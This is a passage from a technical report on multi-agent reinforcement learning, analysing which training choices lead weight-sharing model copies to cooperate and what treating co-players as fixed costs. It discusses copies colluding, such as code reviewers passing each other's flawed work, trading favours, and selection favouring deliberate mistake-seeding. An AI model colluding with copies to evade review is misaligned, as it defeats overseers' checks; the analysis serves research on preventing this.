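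A stop-gradient does matter when a program differentiates an exact formula for the expected return, as in the earlier one-round calculation. Applying it to the copy's probability of cooperating lowers the slope from +1 to −1. The copy runs the same weights, so it still changes with every update, but the gradient omits the effect of that change on the return.

Ordinary self-play also lacks two of the other routes by which a co-player's response can affect an update. It doesn't predict a learning step, and its return normally counts rewards only until the game ends, before the shared network updates. That leaves only the co-player's reactions within the episode. If the copies can remember earlier rounds and already reciprocate strongly enough, cooperating raises each copy's own return. The earlier calculation for two identical independent learners applies directly to copies, so they can end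 in full cooperation or in defection, depending on how strongly they reciprocate at the start. Bertrand and colleagues' Q-learners, which shared one table, also learned to cooperate through reactions alone.

### Rewards that teach copies to cooperate

Small changes to the credit rule can reverse the outcome even in a single round, where copies cannot react to each other. Cooperating lowers a seat's own return by 1 and raises its copy's return by 2. The table shows what each rule contributes to the slope with respect to the shared probability of cooperating.

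| Return that multiplies each move | From seat 1's moves | From seat 2's moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The return of the seat that made the move | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The sum of both returns | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Seat 1's return, for every move | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| The average return, for every move | +½ | +½ | +1 |
| The seat's own return minus the copy's | −3 | −3 | −6 |

Team rewards, which designers use when they want the copies to work together, correspond to the second row. In *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for example, one network acts as both a planner and the workers that carry out its subtasks, and training optimises a global objective across all the roles. A stop-gradient on the copy's behaviour cannot remove the incentive to help the copy, because the reward includes the benefit to the copy.

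Partly shared reward can be enough for the copies to learn to cooperate. If each seat receives its own return plus λ times the other's, its slope is −1 + 2λ, so the copies learn to cooperate whenever λ exceeds one half. A bonus for the number of changes the pair completes would have this effect in the earlier example of two copies that review each other's code. Even if the operator intended only to reward speed, the bonus would also reward each copy for passing the other's flawed work.

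A trainer can also introduce the shared-weight term by accident, for example by saving a whole game as one transcript and weighting every move by seat 1's return, as in the third row. This gives the full gradient of seat 1's return under shared weights. The network learns to cooperate if it plays both seats the same way, but if the prompt identifies the seat, it can learn to defect in seat 1 and cooperate in seat 2. In a zero-sum game, the mistake would be easy to notice because the network would learn to lose in seat 2.

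Masking seat 2's moves or applying a stop-gradient to their log-probabilities would correct this. Neither would be enough if the trainer used the average return, because that average includes the benefit to the copy, so seat 1's own moves would still contribute +½.

### What a centralised critic changes

Many methods train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the return. A centralised critic receives every agent's observations and moves during training, while each policy acts only on its own observations. The critic's effect on cooperation between the copies depends on which return it learns to predict.

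Let a be 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it defects, and let b be the same for its copy. A critic trained on the agent's own return learns 2b − a − 2. Whatever the copy does, this estimate is 1 lower when the agent cooperates, so the agent learns to defect. A critic trained on the joint return learns a + b − 4, which is 1 higher when the agent cooperates. Giving either critic the copy's move makes its estimate more precise but doesn't change the agent's incentive.

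Methods that improve a policy by differentiating the critic's estimate with respect to the moves are an exception. If the program recomputes both moves from the current shared weights, the derivative passes through both. Even a critic trained on the agent's own return then gives a slope of −1 + 2 = +1, where the −1 comes from the agent's own move and the +2 from the copy's. A stop-gradient on the copy's move removes the +2, and so does taking that move from a stored game. These results follow from the payoffs, and this report offers no experimental evidence for them.

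### Group averages

The effect of GRPO's group average on copies depends on which results the group contains. If the results come from the same seat in separate games, as in *MARSHAL*, the slope of −1 changes only in scale.

If the group contains both seats of each game, cooperating raises the group average through the copy's return, which makes the agent's own result look worse by comparison. With K returns in the group, the slope is −1 − 1/K, which is −1.5 for one game (K = 2) and −1.06 for eight games (K = 16). The effect pushes the copies further towards defection, in line with the theorem by Gao and colleagues, but it soon becomes small as the group grows.

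*Breaking the Impasse* warns that a baseline shared by both roles biases the gradients, but this happens only when the trainer calculates the baseline from the same games it is scoring. A shared baseline that does not depend on those games only adds noise.

With team rewards, subtracting a group average does not remove the push towards cooperation. If each game contributes one joint return, the slope of +1 shrinks slightly but stays positive. In all of these cases, then, subtracting a group average neither makes copies cooperate nor stops copies that have another reason to cooperate.

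### When copies' moves are correlated

So far, each copy has drawn its moves independently. If both copies receive the same prompt and the same random numbers, however, they make the same move. Cooperation then always meets cooperation and earns −1, while defection always meets defection and earns −2. When the policy cooperates half the time, the ordinary policy gradient estimate for one seat is

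½ × 2 × (−1) + ½ × (−2) × (−2) = +1.

This equals the slope for a copy with the shared-weight term, even though the trainer credits each seat only with its own return. If the copies share their random numbers in a fraction c of games, the slope is 2c − 1, so they learn to cooperate when c exceeds one half. A stop-gradient doesn't remove the correlation, because the correlation is in the data, but giving each copy its own random numbers does.

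Old data can create a similar correlation. Many Q-learning systems train repeatedly on a replay buffer, a store of past moves and rewards. The correlation arises when the buffer mixes games from periods in which the shared policy was different. Pooling both copies' recent games in one buffer does not favour cooperation.

Suppose the copies preferred cooperation in half of the stored games and defection in the other half, and each independently made its preferred move 95% of the time.

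| Stored games | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Period of mostly cooperation | −1.10 | −0.10 |
| Period of mostly defection | −2.90 | −1.90 |
| Both periods together | −1.19 | −1.81 |

Defecting earns 1 more in each period, but cooperating earns more on average in the combined data because most of the cooperative moves come from the period in which the other copy was also cooperating. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. A Q-learner that keeps one average for each move would assign cooperation the higher value.

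The error disappears if the learner can tell the periods apart, or if it weights each stored move in inverse proportion to the probability with which the policy chose it. The averages are then −2 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. Policy gradient methods that use only games from the current policy avoid the error.

### An agent that plays its own past self

The same correlation appeared in an experiment in which an agent played against its own previous move. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied programs whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. A news recommender, for instance, can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. Designers who want a program to ignore such opportunities may try rewarding it only for immediate results.

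Krueger and colleagues tested this approach with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent's present and future. The reward depends on the agent's current move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | ½ |
| Defected | −1 | −½ |

Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by ½ now and raises it by 1 in the next round, the same ratio of loss to gain as in the payoffs used so far. Constant cooperation gives an average reward of 0, and constant defection gives −½. But the discount factor γ is 0, so the agent should disregard the next round and defect. Agents trained with a simple policy gradient method almost always defected.

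The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the weights and settings of the worst 20% with those of the best 20%. It then randomly alters every learner's settings. Each learner still followed its own gradient with γ at 0, and selection used only the reward from the latest step. Many agents nevertheless learned to cooperate. This happened more often in larger populations and when selection was more frequent.

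A short calculation shows why. An agent that cooperates with probability p probably had nearly the same policy one step earlier, so its expected reward is

p − p/2 − ½ = (p − 1)/2.

This rises by ½ for each unit of p, so selection favours agents that cooperate. The agent's own gradient holds its previous move fixed, so it is −½. Selection therefore adds a term for the agent's past self, much as shared weights add one for a copy.

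Defection also has trouble spreading. If one agent in a group of five cooperators starts to defect, it first earns ½ and selection copies it. On the next step, it faces its own defection, earns −½ and falls to the bottom of the ranking.

In one test, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximised reward summed over a chosen number of steps. Agents cooperated only when the sum covered more than one step, which shows that a longer credit horizon can be enough to produce cooperation. But population-based training had produced cooperation even when selection followed every step, so a longer horizon cannot fully explain the cooperation.

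The other test used Q-learning with γ at 0 and no selection. The learner averaged all its past rewards for each move and explored 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, with both estimated values close to −0.07. In the other runs it learned to defect. Old and new data had become mixed, so cooperative moves mostly followed cooperation and defections often followed defection.

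This result depended on an unusual start. The researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of defecting after a defection and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this kind of start, the learner always learned to defect. Once cooperation appeared, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

### Context swapping and its limits

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step, so a learner's cooperation benefits whichever learner arrives next. Under population-based training, the two compete to survive selection, so helping the next learner lowers the cooperator's ranking.

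Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run became mostly cooperative when contexts were swapped.

Swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news site, where recommendations affected both users' interests and which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but changed the users more. Swapping did not noticeably reduce this change, and it slowed learning without selection. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable here because the users in different copies of the site become different over time, so the best recommendations differ too.

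Selection can have the same effect on copies that play each other. Suppose a developer trains several models by self-play and keeps the one with the highest average reward. In a single round, a model that cooperates with probability p scores p − 2 against its copy, so selection favours cooperation with a slope of +1, even if the gradient within every run favours defection with a slope of −1.

Rotating exact copies of one model between games would not help, because the benefit of cooperating would still go to the same weights. The developer would have to score each model against other models. If every model plays every model equally often, including its own copy, one model's cooperation raises all their scores by the same amount, but only the cooperator gives anything up. Selection then favours defection with a slope of −1, whether there are two models or ten. Scoring models against each other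 is less effective in a repeated game, because models from different runs can still reciprocate.

These figures for copies are calculations. Krueger and colleagues' experiments show that selection can restore an incentive the inner learner lacks, but they show this only for an agent and its past self. The forum post *ai mistake seeding* makes a related argument about language models but doesn't test it. If training rewards only a model's last response, the model has no direct incentive to make early mistakes that it can correct later, but selection over several stages of training could still favour models that do this.

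### Predicting oneself and a copy with one model

An agent can also come to cooperate with a copy through planning. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) analyse agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. Such an agent assigns probabilities to many possible "universes", each specifying the agent's own policy and everything else, including the other agents. It updates these probabilities after its own actions as well as its observations.

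The agent considers each possible action in turn, updating its beliefs as if it had just seen itself take that action and predicting what will follow. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its choice can therefore be evidence about what a similar agent will do, although it does not cause the other agent to do anything.

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent that is certain it faces an exact copy predicts a reward of 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. An agent that treats the other player's move as independent of its own would defect.

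The belief that matters is the probability that the other player is a copy. Meulemans and colleagues give an example in which two identical agents play repeatedly with the discount factor γ set to 0, so neither has any reason to build up future cooperation. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an identical copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same range of policies.

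Let β be the agent's current probability that it faces a copy. When it considers cooperating instead of defecting, its predicted chance that the other cooperates rises by β. This is worth 2β, and cooperating costs 1, so the net gain is

2β − 1.

The agent cooperates if β exceeds one half. This probability grows as the game goes on, because copies always make the same moves and independent players usually do not. If m is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far, then after mutual defection throughout,

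β = α/(α + (1 − α)m).

Suppose that α is 0.1 and that 1% of policies always defect. Of the other 99%, half first cooperate in round one, half of the remainder first cooperate in round two, and so on.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | β | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.18 | −0.64 |
| 2 | 0.258 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
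| 4 | 0.072 | 0.61 | +0.21 |

The agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth onwards. They would cooperate immediately if α were above one half, and never if it were below about 1%. Meulemans and colleagues expect agents that prefer simpler explanations to begin with a high α, because a description of one policy used twice is about half as long as a description of two unrelated policies.

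The result changes if the agent's beliefs about itself are decoupled from its beliefs about everything else. The agent then learns nothing about the other player from its own action. The gain from cooperating is −1, so the agent defects even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with decoupled beliefs behave like ordinary Bayesian agents. In repeated games, they come close to playing a Nash equilibrium, provided their initial beliefs give some weight to what is true.

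Decoupling still allows reciprocity when future rewards count, since two tit-for-tat players are also in a Nash equilibrium. A decoupled agent can still learn that its co-player responds to its moves. It only stops treating its current choice as evidence about the co-player's current choice.

A stop-gradient cannot decouple these beliefs, because the agent's planning does not differentiate through its copy. The designer has to change how the agent makes predictions. One alternative the paper discusses is to update beliefs only on observations and treat each action under consideration as an outside intervention. A sequence model does not do this by default. If a planner adds a possible action to the history and has the model predict what comes next, the model can use that action as evidence about the copy.

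It is unclear how strong this effect would be in trained networks. The proofs concern idealised agents whose beliefs include hypotheses about identical copies. Weis and colleagues' predictive agents, which were based on this framework, still defected when they trained only against another learner. But the learners had separate weights, so the experiment did not test exact copies.

### Which routes a stop-gradient cuts

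The table covers copies that play each other and share weights. "Derivation" marks an entry based on a calculation or proof. The last column shows where the experiments used a different arrangement.

| Route to cooperation | Effect of a stop-gradient on the copy | What else removes it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the copy's move probabilities | Cut | Crediting each seat's return only to its own moves | Derivation |
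| Derivative of a predicted learning step | Cut, if placed on the step | Leaving out the prediction | Experiments with separate learners |
| Copy's reactions within an episode | Not cut | Removing memory of the copy's moves | Derivation; experiments with a shared Q-table |
| Reward earned after the copy's update | Not cut, if training estimates it from sampled rewards | Ending the return before the update | Derivation; experiments with separate learners |
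| Team reward | Not cut | Rewarding each seat separately | Derivation |
| One seat's return credited to every move | Cut, if placed on the copy's log-probabilities | Masking the copy's moves | Derivation |
| Critic trained on the joint return | Not cut | Training the critic on each seat's own return | Derivation |
| Derivative through a critic of the agent's own return | Cut, if placed on the copy's move | Using stored moves for the copy | Derivation |
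| Shared random numbers | Not cut | Sampling each copy's moves separately | Derivation |
| Replay of data from different periods | Not cut | Using current data or reweighting old data | Derivation; experiment with an agent's past self |
| Selection between training runs | Not cut | Scoring models against each other, in a single-round game | Derivation; experiments with an agent's past self |
| Agent's own action used as evidence about the copy | Not cut | Decoupling beliefs about self and other | Derivation for idealised agents |

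## The costs of treating co-players as fixed

Making every agent treat its co-players as fixed has drawbacks, even for a designer who wants copies to defect against each other. Training can become unstable. The finished agent may defect against people and other systems as well as copies, and a shaping co-player can exploit it. Not all of these drawbacks come from a stop-gradient, because an agent can predict its co-player's next step without trying to influence it. But the updates are simpler and less noisy, and the agents avoid some damaging mistakes that shaping agents make.

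### Learners that circle an equilibrium

The simplest unstable game is the one that Kim and colleagues used, written here with losses to keep small instead of payoffs. Player 1 controls x and has the loss xy, and player 2 controls y and has the loss −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. With a step size of α, two naive learners move from (x, y) to

(x − αy, y + αx).

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², by 1 + α², so the players spiral outwards at any step size, as Letcher and colleagues point out. At α = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step and is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps. This happens because each player moves in the direction that would be better for it if the other stayed still, but both move at once.

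Suppose each player now predicts that the other will take a naive step. Player 1 expects y to become y + αx, so its predicted loss is x(y + αx). The slope of this loss with respect to x is y + 2αx, or y + αx if a stop-gradient makes the predicted change αx a constant.

| Method | Player 1's slope | Squared distance after one step | After 100 steps at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | y | × (1 + α²) | × 2.70 |
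| LookAhead | y + αx | × (1 − α² + α⁴) | × 0.37 |
| LOLA with all three terms | y + 2αx | × (1 − 3α² + 4α⁴) | × 0.05 |

The added αx term pulls x back towards zero. The stop-gradient halves this pull, but the players still converge. The instability therefore comes from ignoring the co-player's movement, not from giving up influence over it.

Letcher and colleagues proved a general version of this result. In any game with sufficiently smooth losses, LookAhead converges to a stable resting point of ordinary learning if it starts close enough and its learning rate is small enough. LOLA has no such guarantee, as the tandem game showed.

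### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they do not. If the players show heads with probabilities ½ + x and ½ + y, the matching player earns 4xy on average, so a single round is the same circling game on a different scale. In equilibrium, both players show heads half the time.

Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of each kind on a repeated version, in which players remembered one round and γ was 0.9.

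| Pair | Gradients | Equilibrium play | Standard deviation of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | Exact | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| Two LOLA agents | Exact | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Two naive learners | Sampled | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| Two LOLA agents | Sampled | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The average reward was 0 in every row because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the naive learners' instability did not lower their average reward against each other. But with exact gradients, they ended up with nearly deterministic policies, which a co-player that noticed the pattern could beat. Foerster and colleagues suggest that LOLA agents stay near the equilibrium because exploiting the other player's deviation would leave them open to exploitation at that player's next learning step.

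This experiment did not include LookAhead, so it cannot show whether prediction alone would have been enough. Prediction alone would be enough in a single round, since Zhang and Lesser's theorem covers every two-player, two-action game.

### Training a generator

The same problem arises when two neural networks train against each other. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to tell it from real data. Letcher and colleagues used real data that formed several clusters, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so a successful generator had to cover all of them.

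| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Naive learning | The generator covered only some clusters and kept jumping between them |
| LookAhead | It did the same at first, began to cover more near 8,000 steps and very slowly reached them all |
| LOLA | It covered all the clusters, but often drifted away after 8,000 to 10,000 steps |
| Stable Opponent Shaping | It covered all the clusters and stayed there |

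Training was much slower here without the shaping term, and it never succeeded when the method ignored how the other network was changing. Letcher and colleagues searched for good learning rates, so poorly chosen rates are unlikely to explain the difference.

Two methods designed for stability, consensus optimisation and symplectic gradient adjustment, also covered all the clusters. Agents trained with either method mostly defected in the repeated dilemma. Training can therefore be stable without producing reciprocity, though Letcher and colleagues warn that agents using symplectic gradient adjustment may act against their own interests for the sake of stability.

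### Defecting against everyone else

An agent that learns to defect against its copies may keep defecting when it meets a partner who would have cooperated. Suppose it always defects and its new partner plays tit-for-tat, with the usual payoffs and γ = 0.96. The agent earns 0 in the first round and −2 in each later round, for a discounted average of −1.92 per round instead of the −1 it would have earned by cooperating. The partner averages −2.04 instead of −1, so both lose about a point per round.

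An agent that is still learning can recover from this, because an ordinary learner facing tit-for-tat has reason to cooperate. Once its weights are fixed, it can recover only if it learned during training to adapt to its partner.

The problem occurs in language models as well as in small tables of probabilities: those that Piche and colleagues trained by ordinary reinforcement learning became greedy in every game. But Piche and colleagues paired programs with other programs, as did Foerster, Meulemans and Weis and their colleagues, so their results do not measure how much people would lose by dealing with such an agent.

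### Steering a learner that has no regret

Economists and computer scientists have studied a stricter form of independent learning, in which the learner compares single actions. The learner's regret is the extra reward it would have earned by playing its best single action in every round, assuming the other player's actions stayed the same. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret per round approaches zero as the game goes on.

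In the prisoner's dilemma, this guarantee rules out lasting cooperation. With the co-player's moves held fixed, defecting always earns 1 more, so regret equals the number of times the learner cooperated. A no-regret learner must therefore defect in almost every round, even against tit-for-tat, where it averages about −2 instead of the −1 it would average by cooperating. A policy gradient learner avoids this problem if it credits each move with rewards from later rounds.

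Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how well another player, the optimiser, can do against a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimiser could earn in a single round by announcing its mix of moves in advance and letting the learner choose its best reply. They proved that the optimiser's average payoff per round can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant.

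Many common algorithms are also mean-based, which means they rarely play an action whose total past payoff is well below another's. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which the optimiser can earn more than the Stackelberg value against any mean-based algorithm. The optimiser's payoff comes first, and 0.02 stands for a small positive number.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
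| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The optimiser would benefit from playing Bottom while the learner plays Right, but if the optimiser plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle.

It can get round this by changing its play over time. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action that would have earned the most so far.

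| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser's total | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | +10 |
| 501–510 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −10 |
| 511–1,000 | Bottom | Right | +980 | 0 |

By round 500, Middle would have lost the learner 500 points. Its total rises by 1 point per round once the optimiser switches to Bottom, but matches Right's total only at the very end. The optimiser averages 0.98 per round, and the learner earns nothing. The learner still has no regret, because no single action would have earned more than 0 over the whole game.

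A stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, prevents this kind of steering. It also compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Here, the learner would have earned 490 more by playing Middle instead of Right in the last 490 rounds, so it does not meet the guarantee. Deng and colleagues proved that the optimiser cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. The same limit holds in constant-sum games and when the learner has only two actions. The two-action result does not apply to the naive learners that M-FOS exploited in the repeated dilemma, because they chose among whole policies, not between two moves.

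The optimiser's position can be weaker when it faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which an optimiser facing two no-regret learners earns less than the Stackelberg value, and proves a guarantee based on a different benchmark.

The best way to steer a learner may also be hard to find. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) raised the question of whether an efficient algorithm can find it for mean-based learners. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that no efficient algorithm can come close to the best plan in every game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This offers a learner little protection in practice, because the proof concerns the hardest games and the two-stage plan above needs almost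 no calculation.

### Exploiting a delayed response

M-FOS exploited naive learners in matching pennies as well as in the dilemma. Lu and colleagues report that it scored 0.20 against a naive learner, which corresponds to winning 60% of rounds. It did this by moving the learner's policy in a cycle and staying one step ahead of it. LOLA scored only 0.02 against a naive learner, and despite LOLA's stability, M-FOS scored 0.19 against it.

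These gains are consistent with the result for constant-sum games, which is only that the optimiser's advantage per round fades in the long run against a no-regret learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis identify two sources of this advantage for a large family of learning rules. First, the learner takes time to abandon bad actions, which gives the optimiser a total gain on the order of 1/η, where η is the step size. Second, the learner responds late to changes in play, which gives the optimiser a total gain on the order of ηT over T rounds. If η is 1/√T, both totals grow like √T, so the advantage per round disappears as T grows. If η stays fixed, the gain from delay can continue indefinitely.

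The naive learners in the M-FOS experiment used a different rule, so these formulas do not predict their losses. But M-FOS's cycling also relied on a delayed response. A smaller step size might reduce such losses, but learning would be slower.

### Less computation and less noise

Independent learning uses only ordinary gradients of the agent's own return, while LOLA also multiplies two sums of log-probability gradients, one for each player.

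The product of the two players' sums is noisy. Suppose both players choose at random, so each move adds +2 or −2 to its player's sum. Over ten rounds, each sum has a standard deviation of about 6.3, while the product has a standard deviation of 40. If the return included a constant 1 unrelated to the moves, averaging away its noise would take 40 times as many episodes for the product as for a single sum. LOLA's rule of counting only earlier moves helps, but Foerster and colleagues still describe the third derivatives in second-order LOLA as typically hard to compute from sampled play because of the noise.

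LookAhead avoids most of this computation if the agent takes an ordinary gradient at the co-player's predicted weights, as Zhang and Lesser's method does. The agent still needs the co-player's weights and rewards to make the prediction.

The saving applies mainly to a comparison with LOLA and its close relatives, since Advantage Alignment and M-FOS need no second derivatives either.

### Avoiding a crash in Chicken

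Naive learners most clearly do better than shaping agents in Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. The table shows Lu and colleagues' average scores, with the first-named agent's score first.

| Pair | Scores |
|---|---|
| Two naive learners | about 0 each |
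| LOLA and naive learner | 0.94, −0.97 |
| Two LOLA agents | −85.96 each |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 0.97, −1.03 |
| Two M-FOS agents | −0.01 each |
| M-FOS and LOLA, random starting policies | −0.94, 0.87 |
| M-FOS and LOLA, M-FOS choosing its starting policy | 0.5, −1.5 |

The two players' payoffs add up to zero unless they crash, so a score of −85.96 means the LOLA agents crashed in about 86% of rounds.

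In a single round where the players go straight with probabilities p and q, player 1's average payoff is p − q − 100pq. A naive learner's slope in p is 1 − 100q, or −49 when q is one half, so it learns to swerve. LOLA adds a shaping term to this slope, 100η(1 + 100p), where η is the look-ahead rate, because going straight more often makes the co-player learn to swerve faster. At p = ½ the term is 5,100η, which outweighs the −49 when η is above about 0.01. Each LOLA agent therefore goes straight to make the other swerve, and they crash.

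A stop-gradient on the predicted step might not prevent this. The anticipation term at the same point is 4,900η, because an agent that expects its co-player to swerve also has reason to go straight. Two LookAhead agents could also crash if they looked far enough ahead. Lu and colleagues did not test LookAhead in this game, so their results favour ignoring the co-player's learning altogether, not just cutting the gradient through it.

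Naive learners are safe with each other but lose to any agent that keeps going straight until they swerve. Choosing between LOLA and naive learning is a game of Chicken, because each designer gains by choosing LOLA if the other chooses naive learning, but both suffer heavily if both choose LOLA. The two M-FOS agents almost never crashed, so mutual shaping does not always lead to heavy losses.

Independent learning also reduces the pressure to learn extortion but does not remove it. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, independent learners still extorted an adaptive co-player.

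### Narrower designs

A designer may be able to avoid some of these costs by restricting only part of the training. The table compares the options.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost | Evidence on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent updates for everyone | Derivatives of co-players' behaviour and learning | Reactions within an episode | Instability, lost cooperation, exploitability | Experiments between programs |
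| Cut only between copies | Derivatives of the copy's behaviour and learning | Shaping of outsiders, and reactions by copies | Less cooperation between copies where it is useful | Calculation only |
| Frozen or past partners | Partners' learning while they are frozen | Reactions by the frozen partner | Partners do not improve together | Experiments on joint tasks, not on social dilemmas |
| Shorter credit horizon | Credit for later rewards | Reactions before the cut-off | Neglect of other delayed benefits | Calculation only |
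| Separate rewards per seat | Reward for helping the copy | Reactions within an episode | Less reason to help on joint tasks | One related experiment on a joint task |

#### A cut only between copies

Cutting gradients only between copies lets an agent still shape other co-players. Ordinary self-play has no gradient between copies, so this design matters only when a method like LOLA would otherwise include one.

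The copies may also learn to cooperate indirectly. Suppose an agent with fixed habits cannot tell its copies from outsiders, and the copies ignore its moves while the outsiders play tit-for-tat. Ignoring discounting, each cooperative move lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and an outsider's cooperation in return raises it by 2. The agent therefore gains by cooperating with everyone if more than half of its partners are outsiders. If it has enough memory to tell reciprocators from defectors, it can learn to reciprocate with outsiders, and its copies then have the same habit. Labelling the copies during training might keep behaviour towards copies separate from behaviour towards outsiders, as labels did in the experiment by Weis and colleagues. That experiment had no gradient between copies to cut, so it did not measure the disadvantages of this design.

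#### Frozen partners

Freezing an agent's partners prevents them from learning while the agent trains. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a large system trained this way. An orchestrator model divides a task among sub-agents that work in parallel. The sub-agents ran on fixed earlier versions of the model. The developers trained only the orchestrator and treated the sub-agents' outputs as observations from the environment.

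The developers gave two reasons for freezing the sub-agents, and neither was to prevent collusion. First, credit is hard to assign, since a correct final answer can hide a sub-agent's mistake and a wrong answer does not mean that every sub-agent failed. Second, training everything together could be unstable. Freezing still left some incentive problems. The orchestrator could fall back on doing all the work itself, so the developers rewarded it for creating sub-agents. They also rewarded completed subtasks, to stop it from creating pointless sub-agents, and phased out both rewards during training.

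On broad search tasks, the system was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised an accuracy score from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures do not measure how much performance is lost by freezing the sub-agents, because they compare the system with a single agent rather than with a system whose sub-agents also learned. Moonshot has kept using the training method, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page describes a system with up to 300 sub-agents.

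*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much treating co-players as fixed hurts performance. It compares ways of training a main agent and its sub-agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Training only the main agent lowered accuracy from its level before reinforcement learning, as did training all the agents on a shared team reward, which gave 71.0%. The best method, at 73.5%, trained all the agents but adjusted each sub-agent's credit according to whether its report was useful. Freezing the sub-agents therefore gave lower accuracy than the best joint training, but joint training helped only when credit was assigned accurately enough, which supports Moonshot's concern about assigning credit.

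Leaving partners out of training can hurt performance much more. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), two small language models solved 16% of planning tasks when combined after separate training, compared with 96% after training together. Those partners were absent from training rather than frozen, and both experiments involved agents with a common goal, so they do not show how freezing partners would affect performance in a social dilemma.

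Reciprocity is still possible when the partner is frozen. If the frozen partner already plays tit-for-tat, the agent can learn to cooperate with it. If the designer later replaces the partner with a newer version of the agent, the new partner will have whatever the agent has learned by then. Repeating this many times amounts to independent learning in larger steps.

#### A shorter credit horizon

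If the return ends before the co-player updates, the agent also gets no credit for other later benefits, such as those from leaving useful notes for its next episode.

Heavier discounting within an episode is less selective, because it also discourages investments that don't depend on a co-player. Foerster and colleagues chose a γ of 0.96 for the dilemma because cooperation needs a long horizon, though they found that a lower value made learning more stable in matching pennies. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point now to earn 2 points later by its own work. At a γ of 0.96 this is worthwhile if the reward arrives within 16 rounds, and at 0.9 within 6. To remove the incentive to cooperate with tit-for-tat, the designer would have to lower γ to 0.5, and the agent would then have no reason to give up the point even if the reward arrived in the next round.

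#### Separate rewards

Giving each copy its own reward can also discourage help that the designer wants. In the single-round dilemma, replacing a team reward with separate rewards lowers each copy's payoff from −1 to −2.

The loss may be smaller if the designer can judge each copy's contribution. The best method in *From Delegation to Coordination* gave sub-agents credit for useful reports and outperformed a shared reward. In the earlier example where two copies review each other's code, the operator could reward each reviewer for the accuracy of its reviews. Passing flawed work would then lower the reviewer's reward if the operator could detect the flaws. The copies could still trade favours over repeated reviews if the expected penalty for passing flawed work was smaller than the benefit of having their own flawed work passed in return.
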